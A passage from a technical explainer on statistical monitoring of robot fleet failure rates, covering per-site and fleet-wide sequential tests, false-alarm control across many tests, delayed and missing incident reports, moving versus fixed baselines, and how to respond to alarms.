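The 4.4-day estimate assumes that the rate rises at every site. Suppose the 50 robots are split equally among ten sites and the rate triples at only one. The fleet's overall rate rises from 1 to 1.2 per 1,000 hours, which is below 1.82, so the fleet-wide ratio tends to fall and the test will probably never raise an alarm. The five robots at the changed site work 80 hours a day together, and a separate test for that site would detect the rise in about 44 days.

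Designing the fleet-wide test to detect the smaller rise, from 1 to 1.2, doesn't solve the problem, because the test would need about 306 days. The nine unchanged sites add a lot of random variation and no evidence of the change. With the original test, the fleet-wide ratio tends to grow only if at least five of the ten sites have changed.

An operator can run a fleet-wide test and a separate test for each site. With a threshold of 200 for the fleet and 2,000 for each of the ten sites, the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 1%, since 1/200 + 10/2,000 = 1/100. The fleet-wide test then takes 5.1 days to detect a rise that affects every site, and a site's own test takes 73 days to detect a rise there alone. The site's test takes a month longer than it would if the operator were not also covering the other nine sites.

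Groups other than sites are also worth testing, such as robots with the same gripper version. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that an improved fleet average can hide worse performance with one version of a gripper. For example, if an update lowers the event rate from 1 to 0.7 for 90% of robots but raises it to 3 for the 10% with an older gripper, the average falls to 0.93, and a reviewer who looked only at the average would approve the update.

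### False alarms from many tests

A company that monitors nine variables at each of ten sites runs 90 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 60%. Raising every threshold from 100 to 9,000 keeps that chance to at most 1%, even if the tests are not independent. In the test for a rise from 1 to 3, detection then takes only about twice as long, because the ratio grows exponentially after a change.

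If several sites change together, a less strict rule can detect them sooner. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe one that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sites. With ten sites and a limit of 1%, a single site needs a ratio of 1,000 to be flagged, but two sites need only 500 each and five need 200 each. This rule is useful when a faulty update reaches many sites at once. Other ways of limiting false alarms are slow to detect late changes, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) attributes to thresholds that keep rising over time.

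Someone also has to deal with the alarms. *Eluna* (2026) describes an AI agent that monitors robotic conveying equipment in a warehouse. About 8,000 triggers led to 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. If each trigger produced at most one alert or ticket, about 44% produced neither. These triggers were not necessarily false, but a single warehouse can generate a lot of checking. Staff who receive thousands of alerts may stop reading them carefully and miss the rare one about a hazard.

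### Late and missing reports

The robots record their operating hours automatically, but people often have to report incidents. If those reports take two weeks to arrive, the newest hours always look safe. An operator should therefore test only hours that are at least two weeks old, which extends the delay for the fleet of 50 from 4.4 days to about 18.

Missing reports can be a bigger problem. If staff report only half of all incidents, a true rate of 3 is recorded as 1.5, which is too low for the ratio to grow. If staff have always reported only half, the operator can correct for this by testing for a rise from 0.5 to 1.5, although detection will take twice as long. A change in reporting is harder to handle, because a new app that makes reporting easier could double the recorded rate without any change in the robots.

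Counting records of ordinary work can reveal some gaps. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026) provides data from nine shifts with 148 to 156 jobs each. It excludes another shift with far fewer records, in which an error had stopped the software from creating jobs to refill empty boxes. A shift like that would also have few failures, so counting only failures could make it look unusually good.

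Regular inspections give a second source of failure data. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot with automatic checks for eight kinds of problem. People also inspect the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. Comparing their findings with the robot's log would show what share of failures are missing from the log. In the 96-robot fleet of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators labelled the outcomes, which is practical during a day of training but expensive over years of use.

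Stopping a robot whenever a monitor such as FIPER raises an alarm can also lower the recorded failure rate, because any stopped runs that would have failed are not recorded as failures. Nobody learns which runs those were, so the operator can no longer tell correct alarms from false ones. If operators count these stops separately, they can avoid mistaking the drop for an improvement in the policy.

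### Slow changes and moving baselines

Many monitors compare the present with the recent past so that they adapt to seasons and changes in the work. This can hide a slow decline. If a robot's failure rate rises by 5% a month, it more than triples in two years, but no month looks much worse than the one before.

Jadhav and colleagues included a drift test among their comparison methods. The test needed 30 runs as a reference, but in the recordings from real robot arms, only 15 runs came before the switch to a new task or policy version, so the reference also included runs from after the switch. For three of the four policies, the test never detected the switch. In simulation, where it had enough earlier runs, it was still typically 17 runs late.

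In the second version, the alarm threshold adjusted after every run, so it rose as failures became common. The monitor gave false alarms in 0.5% of successful runs but flagged only 29% of failures. When the threshold adjusted only after successful runs, the monitor flagged 94% of failures and gave false alarms in 8% of successful runs.

An operator can keep a fixed baseline as well as a moving one. The moving baseline helps to date sudden changes. The fixed baseline should be the data behind the failure rate the operator relies on, since the purpose is to learn whether that rate still applies. It will also produce alarms for harmless changes, such as newly painted walls. The operator can add images of the new conditions to the fixed baseline after checking that the robot works normally in them. Adding them without a check would turn the fixed baseline into a moving one.

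### What an alarm should change

A reading outside the written range should lead to an immediate restriction, such as closing a ramp or lowering the load, because nobody has claimed that the robot is safe there. For other alarms, the response should match the strength of the evidence. In the test for a rise from 1 to 3 events per 1,000 hours, a site could send someone to inspect the robots when the ratio reaches 10 and restrict them when it reaches 100. Reaching 10 takes about 22 days, compared with 44 for 100. The lower threshold has a false-alarm probability of up to 10%, which is acceptable if an inspection is cheap.

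The right repair depends on the cause. Hindy and colleagues measured the error in the simulated aircraft's estimates of its position and heading after various responses. The mean squared error was 0.17 before any change.

| Change | No response | Retrain on all data equally | Retrain with more weight on recent data | Replace the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
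| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.225 | 0.759 |

In simulations of 1,000 runs, responding to alarms with the matching repair also prevented all crashes, while doing every repair on a fixed schedule left an average of 3.5 to 5.6 crashes. Some changes came just after scheduled maintenance and caused a crash before the next scheduled maintenance.

Replacing a worn camera with an identical one restores the tested system, so most of the earlier failure record still applies. Retraining, like any other software update, means starting a new record.

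If the alarm follows a software update, comparing the updated robots with robots still running the old version can help explain it. *Physical AI* recommends keeping some robots on the old version in service during a rollout for this purpose. If failures rise in both groups during a busy December, the season is the likely reason. If only the updated robots get worse, the operator should halt the rollout and take the affected robots out of service.

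An alarm about failures means the old rate is probably too low, but the data that triggered it don't give a reliable estimate of the new rate. For example, five failures in 400 hours would set off the test and suggest a rate of 12.5 per 1,000 hours. The true rate is probably lower, because the earliest alarms tend to come when several failures happen close together by chance. The operator should start a new count after the alarm and use a wide range for the rate until the new count includes enough data.

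When only the inputs have changed, the failure rate may be the same as before, but the old record no longer covers all of the work. Suppose a site's 95% upper bound of 1 event per 1,000 hours comes from 3,000 event-free hours, and new lamps then change the lighting for 20% of its work. With no hours under the new lamps, the site no longer has an upper bound. After 300 event-free hours under those lamps, the method used earlier for unequal profiles gives a bound of

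3 × 0.2/300 = 2 events per 1,000 hours

After 600 such hours, the bound returns to 1. These hours count only if the robot works at its normal speed and load. If the operator slows it down as a precaution, the data measure its safety only at that lower speed, so part of the new evidence has to come from supervised operation at normal speed.
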